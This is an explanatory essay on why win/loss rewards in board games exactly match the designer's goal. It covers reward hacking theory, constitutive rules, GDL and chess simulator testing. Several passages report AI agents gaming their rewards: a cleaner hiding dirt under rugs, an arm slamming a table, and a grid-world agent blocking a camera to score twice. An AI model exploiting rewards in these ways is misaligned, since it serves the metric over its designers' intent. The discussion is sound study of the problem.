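# Why board-game rules make outcome rewards a perfect specification

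## Rewards, results and what a perfect specification means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that grades how things went, and over many attempts comes to favour whatever brought higher rewards. It doesn't need to be shown correct moves, but someone has to decide how to compute the reward, which is difficult for most tasks. For a board game such as chess or Go, the reward can simply be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for anything that happens along the way. This reward can match what its designer wants exactly, which is rare, mainly because of the rules of the game.

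### The basic terms, in tic-tac-toe

The learner, which plays X in this example, is the *agent*. The *state* is the current board, and an *action* is putting an X on an empty square. Everything outside the agent, including the opponent, is the *environment*. After the agent moves, the opponent replies, and the resulting board is the agent's next state. The agent chooses its moves using a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each empty square for every board. One game is an *episode*. It ends in a *terminal state* (three in a row or a full board), and the next game starts from an empty board.

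After each action the environment sends back a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode,

$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T,$$

where $T$ is the last step. Chance usually comes in somewhere, through the opponent or through the policy itself, so the quantity to maximise is the average return over many games, the expected return $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$. If every reward is zero until the end and the last one is +1, 0 or −1, then $G$ is simply the result of the game, and

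$$J(\pi) = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss}).$$

This is an *outcome reward*, meaning it depends only on how the episode ends, so an elegant win and a lucky one get the same reward.

The agent then has to work out which of its moves deserved the credit. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the "temporal credit assignment" problem. The usual tool is a *value function*, a learned estimate of the expected final result from a given position. For tic-tac-toe a table will do. Every unfinished board starts at 0, and when play passes from board $s$ to board $s'$ the program nudges the earlier entry towards the later one:

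$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)].$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of a board one step before a win rises from 0 to 0.1 the first time and to 0.19 the second, and by then the value of the board before it has begun to rise too. Over more games, the result gradually affects the values of earlier boards in the table.

Rewards and values are easy to confuse, but a mistake in the reward is much worse than a mistake in a value. If the table overrates a board, later games will lower that entry. Nothing in training corrects a wrong reward to match what the designer meant, because training measures everything else against the reward. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, says that the reward function "defines the goal of the learning agent".

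### Fidelity and learnability

A *specification* is the reward as written, together with the program that computes it. The designer's goal is separate from it and may exist only in the designer's head. According to Barto, success depends on two different qualities, how well the reward frames that goal and how well it assesses progress towards it. *Fidelity* is how closely getting more reward matches getting more of what the designer wants. *Learnability* is whether a learner can improve from the reward with the experience available to it.

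A reward can describe the goal well and still be hard to learn from. In 2016, Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola taught a simulated glider to climb in rising air. Their first reward came at the end of each episode and equalled the altitude gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This described the goal well, but the glider failed to learn from it in episodes of realistic length. A reward given every second, computed from the vertical speed and acceleration of the surrounding wind, worked best. Although this reward didn't measure altitude directly, the glider learned to spiral upwards within a few hundred episodes.

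The wind reward is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the goal. A related technique, *reward shaping*, adds rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. Both make learning easier, but they can also make the reward match the goal less closely. When the mismatch is too large, the result is *reward hacking*, in which the learner gets high reward in a way the designer did not want. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, remarks that writing a reward function is not hard in itself, but that it is hard to write one that encourages the right behaviour "while still being learnable".

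If learnability is missing, the reward curve stays flat and somebody notices. Missing fidelity is harder to notice because the curve may still climb steadily.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, advise rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning, and not for subgoals such as capturing pieces or controlling the centre. Rewarding captures may seem helpful because a beginner loses almost every game, but the agent might learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and each capture adds the customary value of the piece, with 9 for a queen. An agent that captures a queen and then loses collects 9 − 1 = 8, while an agent that checkmates without capturing anything collects 1. Designers can put hints about how to win elsewhere, for example in the value function's initial estimates, which experience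 can overwrite.

Piece-counting can still be useful. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, one of the first notable learning programs, measured its improvement by piece advantage, which Barto describes as highly correlated with winning. But that correlation comes from games that people or programs have already played, and it may not hold as a program learns to play differently.

There is also a way to shape a reward without changing which policy is best. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, uses it, following a 1999 result of Ng and colleagues. Pick any function $\phi$ of the state, and on each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

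$$F = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor, at most 1, by which the return discounts later rewards. To see why it is harmless, take $\gamma = 1$, let $\phi$ be the agent's lead in material, and set $\phi = 0$ once the game is over. Taking a knight now pays +3 on the spot. But each term cancels against the next, so the bonuses over a whole game add up to $0 - \phi(s_0)$, and at the start of a chess game material is level, so that is zero. Whatever lead the agent still holds at the end, the last step takes back. The return is the result of the game again.

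Irpan's warning that any reward shaping risks teaching an agent to optimise the wrong objective is right about the bonuses people usually write by hand, because no later penalty cancels them. It is too strong as a claim about all shaping, since Ng and colleagues showed that one form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Even that form does not fix a bad underlying reward. Osei used it with a proxy reward that counted the cells a sensor did not read as dirty. The agent learned to put rugs over dirt, and finished with a proxy reward of 23 without disposing of any dirt.

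### When a stand-in is safe

How close does a proxy have to be before a learner can safely push on it? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal test. Take a true reward and a proxy in the same environment, with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

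A learner that moves from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises its expected proxy return but lowers its expected true return. If no two such policies exist, the proxy and true rewards are an *unhackable* pair, meaning that raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

Two kinds of proxy pass easily. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same reward, so there is nothing to increase. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Chess tournament points (1, ½, 0) are equivalent to +1, 0, −1 because doubling the points and subtracting 1 gives those values. The remaining question is whether a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent can pass.

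Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If a policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this proxy is safe, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is not safe, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

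Simplifying the reward is sometimes safe, but a safe proxy can become unsafe when the robot's policy involves chance, as policies in reinforcement learning generally do. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten. On average, the attic cleaner scores 1 under the first proxy and the other robot scores 0.9, but their values to the owner are 1 and 1.9. The proxy is no longer safe because it ranks the attic cleaner higher, although the other robot is better for the owner.

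Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. This follows from the linearity of expected return, which is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, multiplied by how often, on average, the policy takes that action there. Each reward function therefore has a constant slope over the space of possible counts. If two nontrivial rewards slope in different directions, some small change in the counts raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. When the set of policies has room for small changes in every direction, the learner can make that change.

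The same theorem applies even if we consider only policies within any fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still leave room to vary a policy slightly in any direction. It does not cover a finite list of policies, where a safe and non-trivial simplification usually exists. The original statement of that exception was slightly too broad. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The counts for two policies always do, so a proxy can only rank the two as the true reward does, reverse that ranking or rate them equal. Tic-tac-toe has finitely many deterministic policies, so the exception can apply to games, but it does not apply to a learner that explores by playing random moves and adjusts its probabilities a little at a time.

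The theorem applies even to outcome rewards. Suppose a designer decides that only winning counts and gives 1 for a win and 0 for a draw or a loss. Policy A wins half its games and loses the rest, while policy B wins 40 per cent and draws the rest. Under this reward A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.4, but with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, A averages 0 and B still averages 0.4. If the designer did mind losing more than drawing, scoring the two alike has made the reward hackable, even though it depends only on the final position.

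Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. A proxy fails if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no training run would ever come close to either policy. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked in practice. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly notes that hackability doesn't determine whether the trained policy does well or badly. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts a proxy as hackable only if the best policy by the proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. Samuel's piece advantage presumably fails the strict test, since some policies capture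 pieces and still lose the game, but it might well pass the looser one with a weak player as the reference.

The strict version is still the useful one for somebody setting a reward, because it identifies the one case that needs no further argument. If the reward is the true objective, or ranks all policies in the same order, no amount of optimisation can improve one while worsening the other. Here, a perfect specification means a reward that meets this condition. The term describes only how faithfully the reward matches the objective, and a learner may still make no progress with it. Most tasks cannot have a perfect specification, because no program can compute what the designer wants. In a board game, the designer wants a win under the rules, and a short program can compute that from how the game ended.

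The theorem takes the environment as given, but in practice somebody has to build that too. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the fix is to change what earns reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or omissions in the environment let the agent skip the challenge, so the fix is to repair the environment. A perfect reward protects only against the first. Being nearly right about the environment doesn't help either. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the same kind of impossibility result for flawed models of the environment, without the exception for finite lists of policies.

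### What makes a game suitable, as five checks

People who build game-playing programs had noticed most of this long before anyone proved theorems about it. In 1995 Tesauro, whose backgammon program TD-Gammon learned from the results of games against itself, explained why complex board games had been such a popular testing ground. They are hard to play well, but their inputs and performance measures are "clear-cut and well defined", and a programmer can easily simulate the board, the rules of legal play, and the rules for when the game is over and who has won.

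In an essay mostly about failures, Irpan asked what the successes of the time had in common, including AlphaZero's mastery of chess, shogi and Go. His list includes near-unbounded experience, a way to introduce self-play (training in which the opponent is the learner itself or an earlier version of it), and "a learnable, ungameable reward". His first example of such a reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in a two-player game. He adds that none of these properties is strictly necessary, but having more of them is better.

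The phrase "learnable, ungameable" names both virtues. Together, the two lists give five questions, which apply to any task that ends in a result.

1. Is the result the goal? A clear-cut measure can be a clear-cut measure of the wrong thing, so Tesauro's criterion is not enough by itself. Irpan supplies the missing part in discussing programs that design neural networks. There the reward is the accuracy of the finished network on held-out data, and he notes that this is what the designers actually care about.

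2. Is the simulator exact and cheap? A *simulator* is a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Exactness serves fidelity, because the agent learns to win the game in the program, whatever game that is. Cheapness serves learnability. Irpan cites a strong Atari-playing system of 2017 that needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to pass the human benchmark on games that most people pick up in minutes. That is tolerable in a simulator, and much less so on a factory floor.

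3. Does every ending have one value? The program must recognise each terminal state and give it a single result, with no judgement call left over. Tesauro lists the end of the game and the outcome as separate things to simulate, and a program can get either one wrong.

4. Are the moves closed? The agent should be able to do only what the rules allow. Irpan passes on a colleague's story of a simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. Nobody had fixed the table to the floor, and the arm learned to slam it so that the target fell within reach. A chess program has no such move unless a bug supplies one.

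5. Can the learner improve from results alone? This one has no answer on paper. A random player facing a master loses every game and learns nothing from a perfectly faithful reward, whereas the same player facing its equal wins some and loses some, which is why self-play is on the list. On how to tell in advance whether a reward is learnable, Irpan has no advice except to try it.

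## Checking that winning is the goal and not a stand-in for it

Most scores stand in for something else. A mark on a fractions test stands in for understanding fractions, and a pupil can raise the mark by memorising old papers. A win at chess is also recorded as a number, but winning is the goal of the game, not a stand-in for some other goal.

1. The rules of a game settle which final positions count as wins.
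2. Winning consists in reaching one of those positions by legal moves. There is no further fact that the result measures.
3. A program can apply the rules to a final position and compute the result.
4. The designer wants the program to win.

The number the program computes is what the designer wants, not just evidence of it, so the reward is a perfect specification.

The conclusion follows from the four statements. Computing the result is a matter of programming, but the claims about what winning is and what the designer wants need more defence.

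### Rules that create what they score

The claim about winning rests on a distinction that the philosopher John Searle made famous in the 1960s. Some rules regulate things people would do anyway, as table manners regulate eating. Other rules, which Searle called constitutive, make a new activity possible. In *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, García-Carpintero quotes Searle's remark that chess "has no existence apart from these rules". Searle later wrote in *Constitutive Rules* that such rules constitute the phenomena they regulate.

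Searle's formula for these rules is "X counts as Y in context C". In a game of chess, an attack on the king that no legal move can answer counts as checkmate. The same position in a shop window is not a checkmate, since nobody is playing. A thermometer can give a wrong reading because the patient has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it. An arbiter can likewise overlook a checkmate, but there can be no error in the rules' definition of checkmate, because checkmate is whatever the rules define it to be.

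The word "legal" matters in that definition. The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a spoilsport who hears that his king is immobilised and responds by waving it in the air. García-Carpintero points out that the international laws of chess avoid this problem by referring to legal moves, whereas one philosopher's paraphrase of checkmate referred only to moves.

People do break the rules of games and carry on playing, which complicates Searle's picture. Gaylord Perry, a Hall of Fame baseball pitcher, is widely believed to have thrown illegal pitches throughout his career, but he was still playing baseball. Some violations are allowed to stand even in chess. Under one set of American rules that García-Carpintero cites, an illegal move stands if it is discovered more than ten moves later. A tournament table can therefore record a win that involved illegal moves. The argument above is about wins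 by legal moves, so it applies to a program only if the program can't break the rules.

Suits also helps to show which contests the argument covers. Filip Kobiela sets out Suits's view in a 2018 journal issue on constitutive rules that Lorini and Żełaniec (2018) introduced. On this view, a player first wants to win, the game then defines winning, and the rules limit how the player may do it. A runner must arrive before the others, but may not cut across the infield. Arriving first is a physical event, so somebody has to observe it, and a camera at the finishing line can fail. When a program plays tic-tac-toe inside a computer, the board is already data, so the program can read every square and detect three Xs in a row without error.

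Suits later decided that some sports, such as diving and gymnastics, are not games in this sense. They have rules and an official winner, but the judges' marks estimate how close a performance came to an ideal. A designer who rewarded a simulated gymnast with a model of those marks would be using a proxy. To avoid this, the rules have to determine the winner without anyone assessing quality.

The hardest objection to the claim about winning comes from another philosopher, Hubert Schwyzer. In 1969 he imagined a country, which Lorini and Żełaniec call Ruritania, where chess is a religious rite. Once a year, each community's priest performs a game to learn the will of the gods. Mate by White means the crops will flourish, and mate by Black means trouble. The Ruritanians follow every rule of chess, and checkmate is the same event there as anywhere else, yet nobody wins or loses. So the rules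 of chess create checkmate, but they don't make it a victory. Lorini and Żełaniec conclude that people must already have the idea of victory before it can be used in the rules. Guglielmo Feis, in the same issue, prefers to say that the two practices differ in people's purpose for taking part.

Either way, the wish to win comes from outside the rules. For a learning program, the designer supplies it by attaching +1 to one kind of ending and −1 to the other. The argument still holds, but this shows how much it depends on the last of the four statements. Suppose a Ruritanian engineer trains a program to play both sides of the rite, with a reward of +1 whenever White mates. The program will soon produce a white checkmate every year, but this won't affect the crops. The board and rules haven't changed, but the reward is now a proxy because the engineer wanted a harvest.

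### Winning as a line of code

The same argument is easier to see in a formal language. Michael Genesereth of Stanford designed the Game Description Language (GDL) so that one program could learn to play any game from a description of its rules. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. GDL can describe both chess and checkers, and a general game-playing program can read either description.

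A GDL description is a list of logical statements. It names the players and gives the initial state, which for tic-tac-toe is nine blank cells with X to move. A *legal* clause lets a player mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. *Next* clauses define the following board from the current board and the chosen move. The remaining clauses cover the end of the game. In the code below, `<=` means "if", `line` means three identical marks in a row, column or diagonal, and `boardopen` means that at least one cell is blank.

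```
(<= terminal (line x))
(<= terminal (line o))
(<= terminal (not boardopen))

(<= (goal xplayer 100) (line x))
(<= (goal xplayer 50)  (not (line x)) (not (line o)) (not boardopen))
(<= (goal xplayer 0)   (line o))
```

The game ends when either player has a line or the board is full. X's player then gets 100 for a line of Xs, 0 for a line of Os, and 50 for a full board with neither. Three more clauses give O's player the opposite values. GDL goal values run from 0 to 100, and dividing them by 50 and subtracting 1 gives the usual +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

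The same clause defines a win for X and sets the reward for it. Nothing else in the description determines who won, so the reward cannot conflict with another definition of winning. Holding the centre square or having two in a row earns no reward, since neither appears in a goal clause.

Swapping the 100 and the 0 in the goal clauses, for both players, produces another real game, in which the player who makes three in a row loses. The board, moves and endings stay the same. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, notes that expert play in this game does not obviously resemble expert play in the ordinary one. Which game the program learns depends on where those two numbers are placed. If they were swapped by accident, the program would still learn to play its game well, and only someone who knew which game the designer had in mind could spot the mistake.

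The argument also holds for games with chance or hidden cards. The original GDL could not express either, but an extension added one keyword for random events and another for what each player can see. The dice make a single game of backgammon a noisy measure of skill, but the winner is still clear.

### Why a score gets worse when an institution borrows it

An institution can't get a perfect measure just by defining one, and C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, has spent years studying why. In *The Score*, Nguyen (2026) observes that games offer "value clarity", meaning that players know exactly what they are trying to do during a game and exactly how well they did afterwards. Institutions offer the same clarity through rankings, follower counts and performance targets, but there it tends to lead people away from what they cared about.

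According to Nguyen, the points in most games are made up, while an institution's metric has to measure something real, such as health or education. This means only the metric can be wrong. Nguyen calls the difference between what an institution measures and what matters "the Gap".

A points total is safe to use in a reward when the winner is decided by it under the rules. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) gives the example of bridge, where a trick in hearts earns 30 points and a trick in clubs 20, and neither number means anything outside the game. Under the rules of bridge, these points determine who is ahead, whereas the 9 points that players give a queen are not in the rules of chess.

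In Nguyen's first job as a professor, administrators defined "student success" as a weighted average of graduation rate and graduation speed. According to Nguyen, this captured almost nothing the philosophy teachers cared about. The administrators might reply that, like the inventors of chess, they had only defined what counts as success. William Butchard and Robert D'Amico, also writing in the issue that Lorini and Żełaniec introduced, discuss a similar case in which a British ministry defines an apple with certain features as "Extra Fancy Grade". Any apple with those features is then Extra Fancy by definition, but the phrase may no longer have its ordinary meaning of a better apple.

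People went on caring about success in the ordinary sense after the college gave it a formula, whereas "checkmate" had no ordinary meaning before the rules defined it. A score is a proxy if changing its formula would leave behind a fact that people still care about. If the college doubled the weight on speed, its success figure would change even though students had learned just as much as before. If the chess authorities made stalemate a win, players would have a slightly different game, with no separate fact about who had really won.

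A few years before ChatGPT, Nguyen asked computer scientists building an AI to make good art what they counted as success. One team used Netflix data and counted an output as successful if it resembled the shows people watched for the most hours. Nguyen objected that this would produce addictive shows rather than good ones. The team asked for a better dataset and said they would optimise for that instead. Nobody had one, and Nguyen thinks this is because what is good about art varies too much between people and occasions for a large institution to record it.

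Police statistics show what can happen once people work towards such a number. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, recounts how New York began to judge its precincts by arrests made and cases closed. At first the figures exposed corruption and bias. Then officers learned to improve them by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, each of which opens and closes a case at once. Suppose a precinct counts tickets as cases and has closed 40 of 100, a closure rate of 40 per cent. If its officers write 100 speeding tickets, the rate rises to 140 of 200, or 70 per cent, without another crime being solved. Nguyen admits learning the story from a television drama, *The Wire*, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence about New York.

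Nguyen accepts that some real-world targets are stable, such as the number of deaths, which everyone counts in the same way, unlike mental health. A designer who wants fewer deaths can reasonably count deaths, but the count has to come from hospitals and registries, whereas a chess program has the final position in memory.

### What Move 37 shows about surprising play

A correct reward is most useful when a program does something that its designers don't understand. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to press down on it. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, although Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth.

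In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, says players were so shocked by the move that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. Marc Lanctot recalls watching in the company's London office, where a colleague explaining the moves briefly stopped talking. The people in the room were unsure for the next hour or two how the game would go. AlphaGo won, and Silver credits the move with a large part in the win.

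Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that the move turned out to be so good because Go has a perfectly specified reward. They point out that if a reward might be wrong, a strategy that nobody understands may be a good one that people had never discovered, or a bad one that has taken the program into unfamiliar situations, where the reward no longer matches what the designer wanted. They add that people can't be relied on to notice that this is happening, or to tell which kind of strategy it is.

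A perfect reward doesn't make every strange move a good one, however. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the same match after misjudging the position that followed an unexpected move by Lee. Its reward was as correct in that game as in the second, but its estimate of who was winning was wrong. A perfect reward makes the result a fair test, so training on results tends to weed out strange moves that are blunders. If the reward is faulty, the same training makes exploits of it more common, because an exploit still scores highly when the game is played to the end.

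Farquhar and colleagues built a small example of such an exploit in a grid world where the agent scores by moving blocks. The designers wanted it to score with only one block, but the reward depended on a camera. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to obstruct the camera first and then score twice. To someone watching only the first few moves, pushing a block in front of the camera might look as odd as a shoulder hit on the fifth line in Go. The reward would favor both moves, but only the Go move would serve the designers' goal.

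Their remedy is to stop training on later outcomes. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, scores each action by how useful it seems likely to be, and the agent learns to maximise only that immediate score. In their experiments, this removed the incentive to set up exploits several steps ahead. They acknowledge that the agent also won't learn plans that are excellent but incomprehensible. They say no human overseer could have predicted how much Move 37 would help, so an agent trained on such forecasts would have had little reason to learn it. That loss may be acceptable when the reward is doubtful. In Go, the agent would miss good moves without becoming any safer, because there is no mismatch between the reward and the goal.

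Silver says that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself and rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. The program could test the old sequences by winning or losing with them, so DeepMind didn't have to decide whether they were better.

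### Perfect for whom?

We have assumed so far that the designer wants to win, which often isn't true. Nguyen distinguishes the goal of a game, which players aim at while they play, from their purpose in playing it. At a party, the goal of charades is to get a phrase across, but the purpose is usually to help people relax, so the evening can succeed even for the side that loses. A reward based only on winning specifies the goal perfectly but leaves out the purpose.

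Putting the purpose into the reward is harder than it sounds. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly for the first time. The father stayed close to bankruptcy for hours before he found out that the boy had been slipping him money to keep the game going. The boy wanted to spend time winning, and finishing the game would have ended that. A program rewarded for every turn it was ahead would have the same reason not to finish off its opponent.

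A chess tutor needs abilities that winning doesn't require. Epstein uses the example of Fool's Mate, a short game in which White makes a couple of innocent-looking pawn moves and Black's queen gives checkmate from across the board. It teaches beginners that a distant piece can still be a threat. Epstein writes that Deep Blue or DeepMind's later program MuZero could report only that there are better openings. Chinook, a checkers program whose makers eventually proved that perfect play leads to a draw, could likewise report only that a better move existed. Epstein was writing in 2022, and a language model can now put an explanation into words, but that ability doesn't come from the win-only reward, which is the same whether or not anybody learns anything.

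Some people want a human-like opponent rather than the strongest one. A strong program can be made to play badly, but its mistakes tend to differ from the ones people make. Researchers at Cornell, the University of Toronto and Microsoft therefore dropped winning as the objective in the Maia project, which they began publishing in 2020. They trained separate versions of Maia on online games by players at different levels, each to predict the move a person at that level would make. The predictions were right roughly half the time, which made Maia a better model of human players than much stronger programs. But matching recorded moves is still a proxy for being human-like, which no rule of chess defines.

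The same reward can be perfect for one designer and poor for another. AlphaZero's reward ignores the margin of victory, which is right for a designer who doesn't care about the margin. Winning at StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, is also fairly well defined, but Farquhar and colleagues note that people may take for granted a limit on how many actions a player can take per minute. Someone who hoped for better strategy will be disappointed by a program that wins by clicking faster than any human could.

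A player who only wants to win may frustrate the purposes of the people who wrote the game's rules. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament for *Traveller*, a science-fiction game, in which each contestant designed a fleet of warships within a fixed budget and a thick book of rules. His program, EURISKO, invented and revised its own rules of thumb instead of learning by reinforcement. It ran simulated battles each night, and each morning Lenat threw out its worst ideas and encouraged its better ones. Other entrants brought modest numbers of large, agile ships, while EURISKO's fleet was mostly small, slow ships with many weapons. The fleet looked ridiculous, but it won the tournament. Lenat gave himself roughly 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40 per cent.

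The organisers changed the rules for 1982, partly to favour more mobile fleets. EURISKO found that a fleet could keep up its average mobility by destroying its own damaged ships, and Lenat won again. The organisers said they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

Every fleet was legal, so by Lenat's objective there was nothing to correct. The organisers had wanted an enjoyable contest between realistic-looking fleets and had tried to write rules that would produce one. EURISKO's fleets showed twice that the rules permitted something else, the second time after the organisers had tried to fix them. Lenat could count the wins in both years as successes, but the organisers could not. Before using a win-only reward, a designer can imagine the ugliest win that the rules permit and ask whether it would still count as a success.

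## Writing the rules as an exact and fast simulator

A designer who has settled on winning as the goal still has to write the game as a program. A whole training game fits in five lines:

```
state = start()
while not over(state):
    move  = choose(state, legal_moves(state))
    state = step(state, move)
reward = result(state)
```

The learner controls only `choose`. The other functions implement the rules, divided much as in the GDL description of tic-tac-toe, and a mistake in any of them means the program learns a different game.

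### What the state has to remember

In tic-tac-toe the state is just the board and whose turn it is. Chess needs more. Chess programmers usually write a position as one line of text, which at the start of the game is

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

The first part lists the pieces row by row, and the rest records what the board doesn't show. White is to move (`w`). Both players may still castle on either side (`KQkq`), which means moving the king and a rook together and is not allowed once the king has moved. The dash means no pawn has just made a double step that would let an enemy pawn capture it *en passant*. The 0 is the number of half-moves (single turns by one player) since the last capture or pawn move, recorded because a long run without either leads to a draw. The 1 is the move number.

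Both `legal_moves` and `step` depend on these fields, and the special moves are easy to get wrong. An en passant capture removes a pawn from a square other than the one where the capturing pawn lands. Both pawns leave the same row, which can expose the capturing player's king to a rook on that row. The capture is then illegal, even though removing either pawn alone would not expose the king.

Even the line of text leaves out the earlier positions, which a program needs to detect repetition. *Article 9* of the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, lets a player claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time. Two positions are the same only if the same player has the move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. If a king moves away and back, the board looks as it did before, but the position is new if the player lost the right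 to castle by moving the king.

A chess simulator's state has to include a record of earlier positions, because the board and the move alone don't determine whether a move completes a threefold repetition. Suppose that, from the start of the game, White and Black each bring out a knight and then put it back. After four half-moves, the starting position is on the board for the second time. If they repeat the same moves, it is there for the third time after eight. The fourth and eighth half-moves are the same move from the same board, but only the eighth completes a threefold repetition.

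In AlphaZero's version of chess, the third repetition of a position is an automatic draw (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Under the FIDE rule, a player has to claim the draw. The difference should rarely matter, because both players can claim, one just before making the repeating move and the other just after. Unless the position is level, a draw benefits one of them, so two players who judged it correctly would reach the same result under either rule.

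If a chess simulator keeps no record of past positions, it can't detect repetition, so the learner trains on a game without repetition draws. A player who is a queen ahead in that game can shuffle pieces back and forth at no risk, but the same habit turns wins into draws in real chess.

If the simulator keeps the record but the learner can't see it, the reward is still correct but harder to learn from. Suppose a learner meets a certain board equally often in two situations: on its first appearance, after which the learner always wins, and on its third, when the game is a draw. If a win scores 1 and a draw 0, the average result is 0.5. A value function that sees only the board can at best predict 0.5, which is wrong both times. Silver and colleagues therefore gave their chess network the last eight boards, along with repetition counts, castling rights and the number of moves without progress.

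In Go, the legal moves depend on the game's history as well as the current board. A player may not immediately recapture a stone if that would restore the previous board, so the same move on the same board can be legal in one game and illegal in another.

### Counting moves to find mistakes

Chess programmers have a standard test for their move code, which they call *perft*, short for performance test. It plays out every legal sequence of moves to a fixed depth and counts the sequences. For a state $s$ and a depth of $d$ half-moves, the count is

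$$P(s,0)=1, \qquad P(s,d)=\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{legal}(s)} P(\text{step}(s,m),\,d-1).$$

Two sequences that reach the same position count separately. The total has to match the published figure exactly. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft Results* gives these totals from the start of the game, along with how many of the final moves were captures, castlings and so on:

| Half-moves | Sequences | What first appears at this depth |
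|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | |
| 2 | 400 | |
| 3 | 8,902 | 34 captures, 12 checks |
| 4 | 197,281 | 8 checkmates |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | 258 en passant captures |
| 6 | 119,060,324 | 46 double checks |
| 7 | 3,195,901,860 | 883,453 castlings |
| 8 | 84,998,978,956 | |
| 9 | 2,439,530,234,167 | 17,334,376 promotions |

White has 20 possible opening moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights. Black has 20 possible replies to each, which makes 400 sequences. At depth four, after each side has moved twice, eight sequences end in checkmate, and all eight are versions of Fool's Mate.

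Sometimes the size of an error reveals its cause. A simulator that lacked en passant captures would give correct counts through depth four and then count 4,865,351 at depth five, exactly 258 too few. For less obvious errors, the Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft* describes a variant of the test called *divide*, which gives a separate count for each first move. The programmer compares these counts with those from a trusted program, plays a move where they differ, and runs the test again one half-move shallower. Repeating this leads to a single position where the simulator allows an illegal move or misses a legal one.

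A simulator can produce the correct count from the starting position and still have bugs. No pawn can promote before the ninth half-move, so a simulator with no promotion code would still find all 85 billion sequences at depth eight. Testers therefore add positions where the awkward rules come up sooner. One of them, nicknamed Kiwipete, has 48 legal moves, including two ways to castle. Another exposed bugs at depth three in chess programs that were several years old. The wiki's figures for that position were wrong for a time, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the simulator has a bug.

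Perft doesn't test everything an outcome reward depends on. It ignores draws by repetition, by the fifty-move rule and by insufficient material, and it doesn't check who won. A simulator can therefore match every published count and still keep no record of past positions. A programmer has to write test games for these cases by hand. The knight shuffle should produce a draw on the eighth half-move and not on the fourth. A similar shuffle in which a king gives up its castling rights should not produce one on the eighth.

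### What exactness does for the reward

Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return in the simulator, and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ its expected return in the activity the designer cares about. For most tasks these functions differ, and the designer hopes that raising $J_{\text{sim}}$ will also raise $J_{\text{real}}$. In chess, they are the same function if the code is correct and the opponent is the same, because a checkmate in the simulator is also a checkmate in the real game.

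The rules don't specify how the other player will move. A win in training is a real win over the opponent the program faced, but it doesn't guarantee a win over anyone else.

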